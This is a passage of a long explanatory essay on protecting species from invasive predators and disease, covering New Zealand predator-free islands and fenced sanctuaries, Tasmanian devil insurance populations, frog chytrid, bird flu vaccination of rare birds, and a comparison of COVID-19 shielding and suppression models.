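An island has no alarm wire to show where an animal came ashore. To test how hard such an animal would be to find, James Russell and colleagues put a radio collar on a male Norway rat and released it on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares in the Noises group near Auckland. They followed it for four weeks and then tried to catch it.

Attempts to catch the released rat failed for months. *Supplementary Methods*, published with the team's paper, describes snap-traps baited with peanut butter, then five more baited with salmon and salami in a tight circle around the rat's den. The team handled the traps through plastic to avoid leaving human scent, and brought in trained dogs. After ten weeks they lost the radio signal. Droppings then turned up on Otata, another rat-free island about 400 metres away, and DNA in them matched samples taken from the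 rat before its release (Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months*). The swim was the longest across open sea then recorded for a rat. The team caught it after 18 weeks by using several detection and trapping methods at once.

The University of Auckland's account of the 2005 *Nature* paper concludes that methods for clearing dense rat populations are unlikely to work on a few animals. One rat is not enough to estimate how long the average hunt takes. But a manager facing a real invasion would know much less than these researchers, who knew the rat was there and when it had arrived, and could at first follow its signal. A pregnant female could found a population in the time they took to catch this rat.

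Norway rats reinvaded the Noises island group six times between 1981 and 2002, about once every three and a half years. Rats were back on Goat Island, north of Auckland, in 1996, two years after their eradication, and crews had to clear the island again in 2005, according to the University of Auckland.

The risk of reinvasion falls with distance, but no distance guarantees safety. Norway rats swim better than ship rats and account for most known rat arrivals. Ship rats more often come by boat, though they appear to have swum about 500 metres across calm water at least twice. Stoats also swim, and Innes and colleagues cite research from Fiordland, where stoats reinvaded islands after eradication. They also cite a list of 28 reinvasions of New Zealand islands by four mammal species, but we cannot calculate a reinvasion rate for each distance from it without knowing how many islands were clear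 and for how long. Even remote islands can be reinvaded through a shipwreck or a deliberate release.

### What the refuges have achieved

The broadest comparison of eradication with continuous suppression is *Long‐term biodiversity trajectories for pest‐managed ecological restorations* (Binny, Innes and colleagues, 2021). It covers 26 sets of records of native plants and animals from 16 sanctuaries between 1996 and 2018, grouped by type of pest control. Native species benefited most where managers aimed for eradication, as they do in fenced sanctuaries. Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Turning the next page on predator control in New Zealand* reports that birds with the longest evolutionary history in the country gained most and, after about seven years without pests, were abundant enough to outcompete introduced birds.

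Other native groups had more mixed results. Plants that possums and ship rats eat did better, and so did wētā, a group of large flightless insects. Some other invertebrates declined, and BioHeritage's *A nationwide analysis of biodiversity outcomes for sanctuaries* suggests that more birds or the remaining mice may have been eating them.

Local groups usually chose the sites, so fenced and unfenced sanctuaries may differ in ways other than their predators. But the ranking fits the history of the most vulnerable birds, which have bred behind fences after failing elsewhere on the mainland. The gap is smaller for other species. Innes observes that many forest birds can increase where some pests remain. The North Island kōkako, a wattled songbird, recovered in several unfenced sanctuaries, although its population grew fastest at Maungatautari.

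Birds also spread from fenced sanctuaries into the surrounding country. Whiteheads and tomtits spread into wider Wellington after their release at Zealandia. The number of tūī, a native honeyeater, in gardens within 10 kilometres of Maungatautari more than doubled after staff cleared the mountain of predators.

It is harder to establish whether those birds survive outside, because a count of birds in gardens cannot distinguish a new self-sustaining population from a steady flow of emigrants that predators kill. Tūī cope fairly well with predators, so many probably survive. A tīeke that flies over the fence enters the sort of habitat where earlier releases failed, and its departure may simply be a loss to the sanctuary. Scofield and colleagues had this problem in mind when they called many fenced sanctuaries expensive zoos surrounded by degraded habitat. That description seems too harsh for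 the birds that have recolonised Wellington, but reasonable for those that still cannot live beyond the fence.

### The dispute over cost

*Cost-effectiveness of exclusion fencing for stoat control*, an early study by Clapperton and Day, recommended fences for large reserves and peninsulas. Scofield and colleagues objected that it had not discounted future spending. Discounting gives less weight to money spent later, so omitting it favours fences, whose costs come mostly at the start, over trapping, whose costs are spread over decades.

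They then surveyed 18 existing and planned fences, totalling 109 kilometres and protecting 7,133 hectares. The building cost was more than NZ$24 million, or $3,365 a hectare. Effective predator control without a fence cost between $11 and $96 a hectare each year at some sites, and between $115 and $155 where the aim was to protect kōkako. They concluded that fencing was ten to a hundred times more expensive.

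That comparison sets a one-off cost against a yearly one. The same paper puts the life of a fence at 25 years, and spread over that time $3,365 comes to about $135 a year, within the range for kōkako. But running costs widen the gap again. Maungatautari's trust has to raise more than $1.6 million a year, about $475 a hectare, on top of roughly $165 a year for the original fence. Even after allowing for inflation, this is well above what the unfenced projects were spending, though not ten to a hundred times more. The results also differ, because the fenced sanctuaries removed up to 15 species, while most unfenced programmes target a few. Innes points out that nobody has worked out what it would cost to keep all of those species at zero on one site without a fence.

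Scofield and colleagues also argued that fences had not yet improved the official threat status of any species. Innes and colleagues replied that it was too early for this test. Officials assess changes over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and almost all the larger fenced sites except Zealandia dated from 2004 or later. Innes and colleagues added that four of the 19 birds whose status improved in a 2008 assessment had been released in fenced sanctuaries. This is weak evidence because the assessment credited island eradications and releases at many kinds of site, and the fenced populations may have contributed little.

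Both groups accepted that a suitable island is cheaper to maintain than a fenced sanctuary and less likely to be reinvaded. Hauturu, a large island reserve near Auckland, cost only about $29 a hectare a year. The sanctuary researchers accepted that fences are expensive, but argued that they bring in money and volunteers that government conservation would not otherwise get. Scofield and Cullen (2012), in *Fenced sanctuaries need critical evaluation*, replied that nobody had disputed their central point, which was that the costs and conservation benefits of fences had still not been properly evaluated.

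*Pest fencing or pest trapping* (Norbury, Hutcheon and colleagues, 2014) used data from two government programmes to model 50 years of discounted costs, adjusted for how far each method reduced predator numbers. A full exclusion fence was the most cost-effective only for areas below about 1 hectare. A cheaper "leaky" fence, which stops most predators, was best from 1 to 219 hectares, and trapping was best above that.

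Trapping is a poor option for small sites because it needs a wide buffer. In the model, the protected area was surrounded by a trapped strip 1,500 metres wide, with one trap for every five hectares. Around a circular site of one hectare, that strip covers about 760 hectares and needs some 150 traps, at $300 each a year. Trapping became the best option above 11 to 15 hectares when the strip was only 500 metres wide or when each trap cost $100 a year to maintain.

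These results support the critics for species that can tolerate some predators. But Norbury and colleagues left out the highly predation-sensitive species that only exclusion fences have adequately protected on the mainland. An agency that wants more robins across a large forest should probably buy traps. If it wants tīeke or hihi on the mainland, it will need a fence and enough income to maintain it.

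Zealandia now has to replace its fence, almost exactly on the 25-year schedule. In May 2025 its managers planned to replace the first 100 metres by the middle of 2026 and then speed up over the following five years. They guessed the whole job would cost $4 million to $5 million. They have to work in sections because taking down the whole fence at once would expose the animals inside to predators.

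### From refuges to a national campaign

In 2012 the physicist Paul Callaghan based a much larger proposal on Zealandia. According to Innes, he suggested twelve zones of 100,000 hectares each. Each zone would have a fenced sanctuary of 1,000 hectares at its centre, intensive predator control without fences on the surrounding 10,000 hectares, and lighter control on the remaining 89,000. Fewer predators would then reach the fence, and birds leaving the sanctuary would enter safer country.

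Callaghan also suggested removing a few key predators from the whole country, and the government adopted that idea instead. In 2016 it launched Predator Free 2050, which aims to rid New Zealand of rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels by the middle of the century. This was an attempt to return from asset protection to eradication. The programme's 2020 strategy aimed to show by 2025 that crews could eradicate predators from at least 20,000 hectares of the mainland and keep them out without fences.

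Predator Free Wellington, a local project, has cleared rats, stoats and weasels from the city's Miramar Peninsula, with residents hosting traps and bait stations in their gardens. The peninsula covers about 800 hectares, much of it suburban, and is surrounded by sea except at a narrow neck where the airport lies. It is defended like a fenced peninsula, but with traps and detection devices instead of a fence. The government has since put another $5.5 million into the project.

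Larger sites without such a convenient shape are much harder to hold. By 2024 the programme was supporting about 20 landscape projects averaging 43,700 hectares, but Innes found that only six aimed to eradicate rats. Some projects had moved to a goal they called elimination, which allows a few animals to be present until staff find and remove them. In south Westland, Zero Invasive Predators, a company funded by the government and a private foundation, has been clearing a large forest core and catching new arrivals in a buffer around it. Innes considered the work promising but too recent to judge.

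He concluded that the national goal could not be achieved with existing tools, because only fences could stop such a range of predators from coming back. He also worried that the campaign was displacing fenced sanctuaries. Only one larger than 25 hectares, a 94-hectare site in Canterbury, had been built since 2016, and Maungatautari was in financial trouble while new money went to unfenced projects. Many sanctuary workers felt left out. At their annual workshop in August 2024, 53 of 61 voters disagreed that their project was part of Predator Free 2050.

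In May 2025 the government announced that it would close Predator Free 2050 Ltd, the state-owned company that had funded many of the large projects, and transfer its work to the Department of Conservation. The government kept the national target and later widened it to include feral cats. According to *举全国之力杀猫，猫怎么成了新西兰公敌？* (杨, 2026), a single cat killed 102 short-tailed bats in a week near Mount Ruapehu in 2010. The new target excludes pet cats, but people still disagree about unowned strays that depend on the public for food.

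Spending has continued since the company's closure was announced. New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) announces $10 million over five years, some of it for the first project to eliminate predators from an urban part of mainland Auckland. New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) announces $3.9 million for the Dunedin area, where crews have already cleared possums from the Otago Peninsula. They will now try to remove stoats, feral cats and possums from land between Port Chalmers and the Orokonui sanctuary. If they succeed, fewer of these animals should reach Orokonui's fence. Innes warned, however, that targeting only some species could leave more weasels and mice outside a sanctuary.

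Predator suppression still covers far more ground than either predator-free islands or fenced sanctuaries. In 2026 the South Island's beech forests dropped an exceptional crop of seed, which feeds a surge of rats and then stoats. The Department of Conservation responded with its largest control programme yet, covering a million hectares, or 12% of public conservation land (New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026)). Crews will have to return after later seed crops because surviving predators will breed again.

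Zealandia's managers hope New Zealand will be free of predators by the time their new fence wears out, around mid-century. They should plan to build a third fence unless someone finds a way to stop predators reinvading across open country.

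## Can a species be kept safe from a wildlife disease that cannot be contained?

When a disease can cross a sanctuary's fence, or already circulates inside it, conservationists can take some animals away and breed them where the disease is absent. This group, called an insurance population, preserves the species if the wild population dies out. The aim is to return its descendants to the wild, so they must still be able to live there, sometimes after decades in captivity.

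### Founders and breeding

A colony's founders are the wild animals from which it descends. Breeding cannot recover a gene variant that no founder carried. Geneticists often measure variation as heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population differ. A sample of *N* unrelated founders carries, on average, 1 − 1/(2*N*) of the wild population's heterozygosity, so 20 founders carry an average of 97.5% of it. Rare variants are easier to miss, which is one reason to collect more founders.

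The colony then loses some variation in every generation, because chance decides which copies of a gene the offspring inherit. After *t* generations the share remaining is:

(1 − 1/(2*Nₑ*))^*t*

The effective population size, *Nₑ*, is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. It is usually well below the number of animals, since some never breed and others have many young. Managers raise it by keeping a pedigree, pairing animals from under-represented families and limiting the offspring of the rest.

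Programmes commonly try to keep 90% to 95% of the original genetic variation for 50 to 100 years. The one for the Tasmanian devil, a carnivorous marsupial, aimed for 95% over 50 years, according to *No evidence of inbreeding depression in a Tasmanian devil insurance population*. If a devil generation lasts two years, that is 25 generations, and the formula gives a required effective size of about 240. A 90% target would require about 120. Breeding from older animals reduces the required size because fewer generations pass in the same period. At three years per generation, the 95% target requires about 160.

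New arrivals stay in quarantine until managers are confident they are healthy, which takes longest for diseases that stay hidden for months. Managers also split the colony across several sites so that a single event is less likely to harm every animal, but the sites have to exchange animals to limit inbreeding, and each exchange could spread disease.

### The Tasmanian devil

In 1996, people photographed Tasmanian devils with large facial tumours in north-east Tasmania. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (McCallum and Jones, 2006) reports that by 2005 the tumours occurred across more than half of the species' range. The disease is a cancer that began in a single female devil and spreads when devils bite each other. Living cells from one animal's tumour can take hold in the other and grow into a new tumour, which is almost always fatal.

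Many diseases spread more slowly as they kill their hosts, because the survivors meet less often. Tasmanian devils pass on the disease by biting each other while mating and competing for food, and they keep seeking mates when few are left. Early models assumed that transmission depended mainly on the share of devils infected, whatever their density, and predicted extinction.

Managers first tried to remove the disease from the Forestier Peninsula, in the south-east, by trapping devils and killing those with tumours. The trial did not reduce the share of devils infected, according to *Model of Selective and Non-Selective Management of Badgers (Meles meles)*, which considers whether similar culling could work for badgers. It probably failed because the tumour has a long latent period, so trappers released infected devils that still looked healthy. Culling might also have changed the tumour.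 In principle, killing visibly sick animals favours tumours that grow slowly or stay hidden, because their hosts have longer to pass them on. *Anthropogenic selection enhances cancer evolution in Tasmanian devil tumours* examined this possibility using samples from 253 diseased devils, many from the peninsula.

The insurance programme began in 2006. Staff took 122 founders from the wild in four intakes between 2005 and 2008, choosing young devils that were leaving their birthplaces, mostly in the north-west, which was still free of the disease. They added these to 112 captive devils descended from only 25 founders. Nobody knew how closely the wild founders were related, which makes any pedigree built on them less reliable. Wright, Morris and colleagues therefore developed a test that measures genetic variation directly from the animals' DNA, described in *Development of a SNP-based assay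 for measuring genetic diversity* (2015).

A decade after the programme started, it held more than 650 devils in 35 zoos, fenced enclosures, an island and a fenced peninsula, according to *Increasing generations in captivity is associated with increased vulnerability of Tasmanian devils*. An effective size of 240 would be a little over a third of that number, which is demanding but possible if breeding is closely controlled. The programme had succeeded as a safeguard in case the tumour reached every devil in Tasmania.

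### Maria Island

Devils in pens do not have to find food or hold a territory. To let some devils live more naturally, managers released them on Maria Island in 2012 and 2013. The island covers about 100 square kilometres, lies 4 kilometres off Tasmania's east coast, and had no history of devils or of the tumour.

The island had large colonies of little penguins and short-tailed shearwaters, both burrow-nesting seabirds. By 2016, surveyors could not detect either species at two of the main colony sites. *DNA metabarcoding reveals a broad dietary range for Tasmanian devils* used DNA to identify what the devils had been eating, and found each species in more than a quarter of samples. The method cannot distinguish a penguin that a devil killed from one that it found dead, but the birds disappeared soon after the devils were released, which makes predation the most likely explanation. BirdLife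 Tasmania, a conservation group, said in 2021 that the island had lost about 3,000 breeding pairs of penguins.

The devils ate mostly kangaroos and wallabies, whose numbers on the island stayed level or rose. This steady food supply probably made things worse for the penguins, because a predator that can live on wallabies does not decline when it runs out of birds. Managers introduced devils to Maria Island to protect the devils, whereas New Zealand's managers clear islands of introduced predators to protect animals like the penguins.

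The island has also done less than the zoos to preserve genetic variation. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025) report in *The devil in more detail* that inbreeding has decreased in the zoos and wildlife parks, where staff choose the breeding pairs, but not on Maria Island, where the devils choose their own mates.

### Are wild devils adapting?

In 2013, *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* described the collapse or extinction of the Tasmanian devil as probable unless people could establish and protect tumour-free populations. Wild devils have fared better than that and still live throughout their range, although their numbers fell by an average of 77% at nine infected sites.

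Storfer and colleagues argue that the devil and the tumour are evolving together. They cite signs of recent natural selection in 186 parts of the devil genome, and a growing number of wild devils whose tumours have shrunk without treatment. A comparison of eight such cases with seven ordinary ones linked the recoveries to three regions of the devil genome and one mutation in the tumour, though the sample was small. In another analysis, particular combinations of devil and tumour genes explained about 32% of the variation in how soon devils became infected, compared with 12% for devil genes alone and 8% for tumour genes alone. Coevolution would produce this pattern, but it could do so without the disease becoming less deadly.

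Patton and colleagues made the strongest claim in 2020. They used 51 tumour genomes to estimate the effective reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infected devil causes. They concluded that it had peaked at about 3.5 and fallen to about 1, the level at which case numbers stay steady.

Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024), in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, reject that result. Sequencing machines read each stretch of DNA many times to separate real mutations from errors, and 30 reads is a common minimum for cancers. The 2020 data had a median of 15, or 9 after allowing for healthy tissue in the samples. The typical sample was missing 47% of the 1,311 mutations that every one of these tumours should carry. The 2020 study's mutation rate was also about 1,300 times the estimate by Stammnitz and colleagues. They concluded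 that most of the mutations it reported were errors, and that the family tree and reproduction number built on them were worthless.

Storfer and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2020 study, accept that its mutation rate was too high. They say that a reanalysis that follows the critics' standards and includes their data still shows the fall to about 1. This partly answers the complaint about errors. But Stammnitz and colleagues also objected that both groups had picked tumours to cover as many places and lineages as possible. Estimating a reproduction number requires something closer to a random sample, and combining two selective samples does not provide one. The survival of wild devils for nearly 30 years is better evidence than this estimate.

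In one model that simulated 50 generations of devils, about a century, the tumour died out in 57% of runs, both survived in 22%, and the devils disappeared in 21%. Storfer and colleagues present a newer model, which includes evolution, as more hopeful because devils persisted in 77% of runs "versus 57%". This comparison is misleading because the 57% excludes the older model's runs in which both species survived. Including them gives 79%, so the devil's chances of survival are nearly the same in both models. The results differ for the tumour, which survives alongside the devil in half of the newer model's runs, compared with 22% of the older model's. In those runs of the newer model, the devil population recovers to only about 60% of its former size.

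A risk of more than one in five is a good reason to keep the insurance population. The second transmissible cancer is another reason. *The Origins and Vulnerabilities of Two Transmissible Cancers in Tasmanian Devils* reports that routine screening found it in 2014. It arose separately, in a male devil, and has mostly stayed on a peninsula in the south-east, but is slowly moving north. In laboratory cultures it grew twice as fast as the first tumour and outcompeted it. Devils that have evolved some resistance to one cancer may have none to the other.

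Whether managers should use captive devils to top up wild populations is much less clear. Captive devils descend from animals taken from the wild before the tumour could select for resistance, so releasing them could dilute any resistance that wild devils have since evolved. Extra devils could also help the tumour spread, because recent studies suggest that density does affect transmission. Storfer and colleagues cite an analysis that found captive breeding and release would be expensive and add few devils. The captive population may still be worth keeping as insurance against a disaster.

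### Frogs without a safe stream

Chytrid, a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians, has caused declines and extinctions on several continents. Nobody knows how to clear it from a rainforest. Some frog species carry it without dying, so it remains in a stream after the vulnerable species have gone.

In Panama, the fungus advanced from west to east along the mountains, which gave biologists time to collect frogs before it arrived. When it reached the area around El Valle in 2006, rescuers were keeping frogs in hotel rooms because their permanent centre was not ready. The Panamanian golden frog, a national emblem, has had no confirmed sighting in the wild since 2009. It breeds well in captivity, and zoos have kept it for more than 20 years, but the fungus is still in the streams where it used to live.

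Captive frogs need live insects, clean water and rooms that stop infections passing between species, so a rescue centre can keep only a limited number. It must choose between saving more species and saving more genetic variation within each. Suppose a centre has room for 1,000 adult frogs, its effective population size is a third of the headcount, and a generation takes two years. If it keeps one species for 50 years, that species retains about 96% of its variation. With five species, each retains about 83%, and with ten, about 69%. Other conservation agencies also have to decide which species to prioritise, but a rescue centre may have only a few months to do so before the fungus arrives.

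Antifungal baths can cure a captive frog, but they do not protect it once it returns to an infected stream. The most encouraging results have come from frogs that stayed in the wild. In California's Sierra Nevada, the fungus wiped out many populations of a yellow-legged frog, but a few recovered while still infected. *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery* (Knapp, Wilber and colleagues, 2024) describes moving frogs from these recovering populations to lakes that had lost theirs. Many of the transplanted frogs survived and bred, although the fungus was still there.

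An Australian species has recovered without anyone moving it. For *Population Recovery following Decline in an Endangered Stream-Breeding Frog* (2013), Newell, Goldingay and Brooks marked and recaptured Fleay's barred frogs for seven years along two streams 30 kilometres apart. The species had declined severely, probably because of chytrid, but numbers at these streams rose threefold to tenfold. These counts cannot show whether the frogs had become resistant or conditions had become worse for the fungus.

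These recoveries show a weakness in collecting animals before an epidemic arrives. A captive colony preserves the variation from which resistance might evolve, but resistant animals have no advantage there without the disease. Rescuers who hope to release frogs one day should therefore keep searching for wild survivors and protect the streams where those survivors live, even if only a few frogs remain.

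Resistance does not guarantee a successful release either. Klop-Toker, Valdez and colleagues followed endangered green and golden bell frogs that conservationists had released into specially built ponds in Australia (*We Made Your Bed, Why Won’t You Lie in It*, 2016). The frogs failed to breed there, and a food shortage may have been as much to blame as disease.

### Vaccinating rare birds

Managers have been able to protect some animals from H5N1 bird flu without isolating them, because a poultry vaccine already existed. The first prominent case was the California condor, a vulture that captive breeding had brought back from about two dozen birds. In 2023 the virus killed 21 condors in the Arizona and Utah flock, and the US government approved emergency vaccination of the species.

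New Zealand acted before H5N1 arrived. Its Department of Conservation had already tested a vaccine on five native species when the virus appeared in migratory seabirds in Australia in mid-2026. The department then decided to vaccinate about 300 core breeding kākāpō, takahē, shore plovers, black stilts and orange-fronted parakeets. According to the department's *DOC to vaccinate ‘at risk’ birds against bird flu* (2026), all of these birds lived in captivity or, for kākāpō and takahē, on offshore islands. This meant staff could catch each bird twice to give it the two doses it needed, a month apart.

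New Zealand confirmed its first case of H5 bird flu on 15 July, in a brown skua on a beach near Wellington, and a native hawk tested positive two days later. Ministers accepted at once that they could not eradicate the virus (New Zealand Government, *Bird flu work steps up*, 2026). By 18 July staff had vaccinated 81 birds and added the brown teal to the vaccination list (NZ Department of Conservation, *DOC on high alert after second H5 bird flu case*, 2026).

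The department calls the vaccine safe and effective, but its trial measured antibodies, and nobody yet knows how well they protect these species from infection. 王 (2026), in *新西兰将为极危野生鸟类接种H5N1疫苗*, reports that antibodies stayed at useful levels for at least six months in four of the five species but fell after three months in the black stilt. A vaccine that prevented deaths but not infection would still be valuable for a species with so few birds. But if the virus stays in New Zealand, staff will probably have to keep repeating the injections.

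Most threatened birds will get no vaccine. An epidemiologist warned in Xinhua's *H5N1 bird flu could take hold in New Zealand within months* (2026) that the critically rare fairy tern could face extinction if the virus spreads. Little penguins were also off the list in September, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *Little penguins left off bird flu vaccine list*. The department chose species that were both at serious risk and possible to inject twice, so a bird in great danger can miss out because it is hard to catch.

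Australia began later and faced a much larger outbreak. When the federal government announced its vaccination programme on 11 August, the agriculture minister said that nobody could stop the virus spreading among wild birds. The programme started with captive birds, and zoos expanded their breeding of endangered species (Xinhua's *Australia to vaccinate vulnerable species against H5N1 bird flu* (2026)). Two weeks later, South Australia approved vaccination for about 100 birds of 30 species at one wildlife park, including critically endangered orange-bellied parrots and regent honeyeaters. By then the country had about 12,000 vials of vaccine, according to Xinhua's *South Australia announces H5N1 bird flu vaccination program for captive species* (2026), so vaccination was probably limited more by how many birds people could catch than by vaccine supply.

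In October, biologists began a vaccine trial on wild shy albatrosses on Albatross Island, off Tasmania. They plan to give up to 100 birds two doses each and then watch them with remote cameras (Kuta, 2026, *Wildlife Biologists Start Vaccinating Shy Albatrosses by Hand*). Nesting albatrosses return to the same spot, which makes a second dose more practical than it would be for most wild birds.

Australia had 757 confirmed outbreaks in wildlife by 3 December, including 352 in South Australia and 250 in Victoria, according to the federal agriculture department (DAFF, *Latest data*). Each outbreak can involve many animals, and officials no longer test every species in areas where they know the virus is spreading, so the total is a poor guide to how many animals have died. In August, four environmental, land management and scientific organisations published the *$200 million rapid-response action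 plan to protect Australian wildlife at greatest risk* (Biodiversity Council). Vaccinating a few hundred captive birds leaves seals and large seabird colonies exposed.

### Ways out of captivity

Captive animals can return safely if the disease fades, if the species becomes resistant, or if someone develops a vaccine or treatment that works in the wild.

A disease is most likely to fade when it has only one host. The devil tumour cannot survive without devils, which is why it dies out in many of the simulations. Chytrid and bird flu infect many species, including some that tolerate them. Neither depends on the rare animals managers are trying to save, so waiting for either to disappear is a poor plan.

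A population can develop resistance only through exposure to the disease, and it must be large enough to survive the losses. Resistance can also be incomplete. A population reduced to a quarter of its former size may survive the disease but remain vulnerable to traffic or a bad breeding season. Managers could breed wild survivors with captive animals to combine resistance with genetic variation, but they would need to test the offspring before releasing many.

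For devils, Storfer and colleagues regard a vaccine as the most promising and cheapest option, though they are unsure that anyone can make one. *Immunization Strategies Producing a Humoral IgG Immune Response* reports antibodies in most of the devils that researchers immunised before release, an early step towards protection. Delivery would be the next problem, because an injection that needs two captures suits 90 kākāpō on known islands far better than thousands of devils spread across Tasmania. Vaccine in edible baits helped to clear rabies from foxes across much of western Europe, and a similar bait would spare managers from trapping each devil.

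The longer these solutions take, the more the captive animals change. Animals that stay calm around people and breed readily in pens leave the most descendants, so a colony can adapt to captivity even if it keeps most of its genetic variation. Young animals also miss what they would have learned from wild parents. These changes can be fatal after release. *Increasing generations in captivity is associated with increased vulnerability of Tasmanian devils* found that devils returned to the wild were more likely to be killed by vehicles if their families had spent more generations in captivity.

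Breeding from older animals slows both this change and the loss of variation. Releasing devils from Maria Island instead of from zoos might also help, since the island devils already feed themselves and avoid people. But they have little experience with traffic, because visitors cannot bring cars to the island.

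## Would focused protection have worked better than broad suppression against COVID-19?

Governments facing COVID-19 had some control over its spread because they could restrict how much people met, whereas conservationists who take frogs or Tasmanian devils into captivity usually can't control how far disease spreads among the animals they leave behind. In the autumn of 2020, before anyone knew whether the leading vaccines worked, scientists disagreed publicly over how to use that control. Some wanted to keep suppressing the virus across the whole population. Others wanted to let it spread among people at low risk and focus on shielding, which means asking or helping people at high risk to avoid contact with others.

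### The Declaration and the Memorandum

On 4 October 2020, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed what they called focused protection. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Great Barrington Declaration* (2023) is the copy that the inquiry took as evidence.

The Great Barrington Declaration put the risk of death from COVID-19 more than a thousand times higher in the old and infirm than in the young, and considered the virus less dangerous to children than influenza. It argued that lockdowns were doing damage that would outlast the pandemic, including missed childhood vaccinations, worse outcomes from heart disease, fewer cancer screenings and declining mental health. The heaviest burden, it argued, fell on the young and the working class.

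The Great Barrington Declaration argued that health authorities could keep the virus away from the vulnerable. Care homes would use staff who had already recovered, test other staff and visitors often, and move staff between sites as little as possible. Retired people at home would have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. Everyone else would return to normal life immediately, with schools, restaurants and sports open. Enough of them would catch the virus and recover to produce herd immunity, in which so many people are immune that infections stop growing. The danger to the vulnerable would then fall.

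Ten days later, Alwan, Burgess and colleagues (2020) answered in *The Lancet* with *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*, a letter that became known as the John Snow Memorandum. They pointed out that the virus killed several times as large a share of those infected as seasonal influenza and left some young, healthy people with lasting illness. They agreed that lockdowns had harmed health and the economy, but said the harm was often worse where governments had failed to use the time to build systems for controlling the virus. Pimenta, a doctor who signed the letter, called lockdowns a last resort.

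The John Snow Memorandum of October 2020 rejected separating the vulnerable, who made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, because isolating that many people for long would be practically impossible and unethical. It also warned that nobody knew how long immunity lasted, and that epidemics would recur if it faded. It called on governments to hold down transmission until vaccines and treatments arrived "within the coming months", and cited Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand as proof that this could be done.

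The Memorandum also called for special efforts to protect vulnerable people. The disagreement was about whether to let the virus spread among everybody else while making those efforts.

### How herd immunity works

The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, the average falls to *R*₀(1 − *p*). Cases decline once this drops below 1, which happens when *p* exceeds

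1 − 1/*R*₀

With an *R*₀ of 3, a common estimate for the original virus, the herd immunity threshold is two-thirds of the population. Shielding makes that threshold harder to reach because all the immunity has to come from the people who are not shielding. If 7% of the population shields, about 72% of the rest must become immune before the shielders can safely return to normal. If 30% shields, the figure is 95%.

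The formula can overestimate the herd immunity threshold, because people with the most contacts tend to catch the virus early and their immunity then blocks more transmission than average. Cases begin to fall once the threshold is reached, but the epidemic continues because people already infected go on infecting others. With an *R*₀ of 3 and no attempt to slow it, an epidemic would eventually infect about 94% of the population.

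Fading immunity is a more serious problem. If immunity lasts 240 days on average, about 186,000 people would have to catch the virus again every day to keep two-thirds of the UK's 67 million people immune without a vaccine. *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta* (2023), her evidence to the inquiry, distinguishes immunity to infection, which fades, from protection against severe disease, which can last. The distinction is sound, and it is reassuring for people who have recovered. It is much less help to people who have shielded successfully, because they have never been infected and so depend on other people's immunity to infection, which fades.

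New variants can undo herd immunity in two ways, by infecting people who were immune to the older virus and by spreading more easily. The Alpha variant, which took over in England that winter, was roughly 50% more transmissible than its predecessors. If *R*₀ rises from 3 to 4.5, the herd immunity threshold rises from 67% to 78%, so a population that had just reached the old threshold would fall short of the new one.

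### What the models found

The most direct computer test of focused protection is a University of Bath study, *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19* (Smith, Yates and Ashby, 2022). It simulated a city of a million people, 7% of whom were at higher risk, with about a tenth of that group living in care homes. The model used an *R*₀ of 3 and an infection fatality rate of 5% for higher-risk people and 0.1% for everyone else. In the main runs, immunity never faded. Shielding started immediately and ended when weekly new cases fell below 60 per 100,000 people.

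| Shielding | Deaths per 100,000 people | Equivalent for England | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 415 | 231,000 | about 18 times capacity |
| 80% effective | 222 | 123,000 | about 10 times capacity |
| Perfect | 88 | 49,000 | about 10 times capacity |

Almost all the deaths under perfect shielding were among people at lower risk. The Declaration's thousandfold difference in risk of death is between the extremes of age and health, but a policy has to draw a line between higher and lower risk, and most people just below that line are adults. The difference between the two groups in this model was fiftyfold. The model also kept death rates constant however full the hospitals became, so a real epidemic of this size would probably have killed more people.

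In the simulation, shielding that was 80% effective led to two and a half times as many deaths as perfect shielding. The same arithmetic applies to breaches of any refuge. In an epidemic that infects 94% of people, an ordinary person has a chance of exp(−3 × 0.94), or about 6%, of escaping infection. Someone with a fifth of the usual contacts has a chance of exp(−0.2 × 3 × 0.94), or about 57%, so 43% of shielders still catch the virus. (The deaths in the simulation imply a slightly lower figure, about 38%.) If the authorities instead held infections to 10% of the general population until a vaccine was ready, only about 2% of shielders taking the same precautions would catch the virus.

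Even 80% may be optimistic. Smith and colleagues cite official surveys from May to July 2020 in which only 58% to 63% of England's most clinically vulnerable people avoided contact completely. About 74% lived with someone else, and 15% lived with a child under 16.

In the Bath simulations, imperfect shielding still produced 47% fewer deaths than no shielding, but the researchers did not simulate the main alternative, which was to suppress the virus until people could be vaccinated. Their most surprising result was that deaths rose from 88 to about 300 per 100,000 when lower-risk people halved their contacts during perfect shielding. Too few people became immune, and a second wave reached the vulnerable after shielding ended. This result supports the Declaration if no vaccine is coming, but reducing contacts saves lives if a vaccine arrives before shielding ends.

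An Edinburgh team, van Bunnik, Morgan and colleagues (2021), was more favourable to shielding in *Segmentation and shielding of the most vulnerable members of the population*. They did their analysis in April and May 2020, when Britain was looking for a way out of its first lockdown. They divided the population into a vulnerable 20%, another 20% called shielders, who lived with or cared for the vulnerable, and a general 60%. They used an *R*₀ of 2.8 and assumed that immunity lasted a year on average. In their model, the vulnerable received more protection after lockdown than before, while restrictions on everyone else eased gradually over 12 weeks.

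A second wave followed, but it peaked lower among the vulnerable than the first had. In the year after lockdown, 19% of vulnerable people caught the virus, compared with 60% of everyone else. The team estimated that a vulnerable person was 16 times as likely to become severely ill. At that ratio, the amount of severe disease was about 55% lower than if the vulnerable had caught the virus as often as everyone else.

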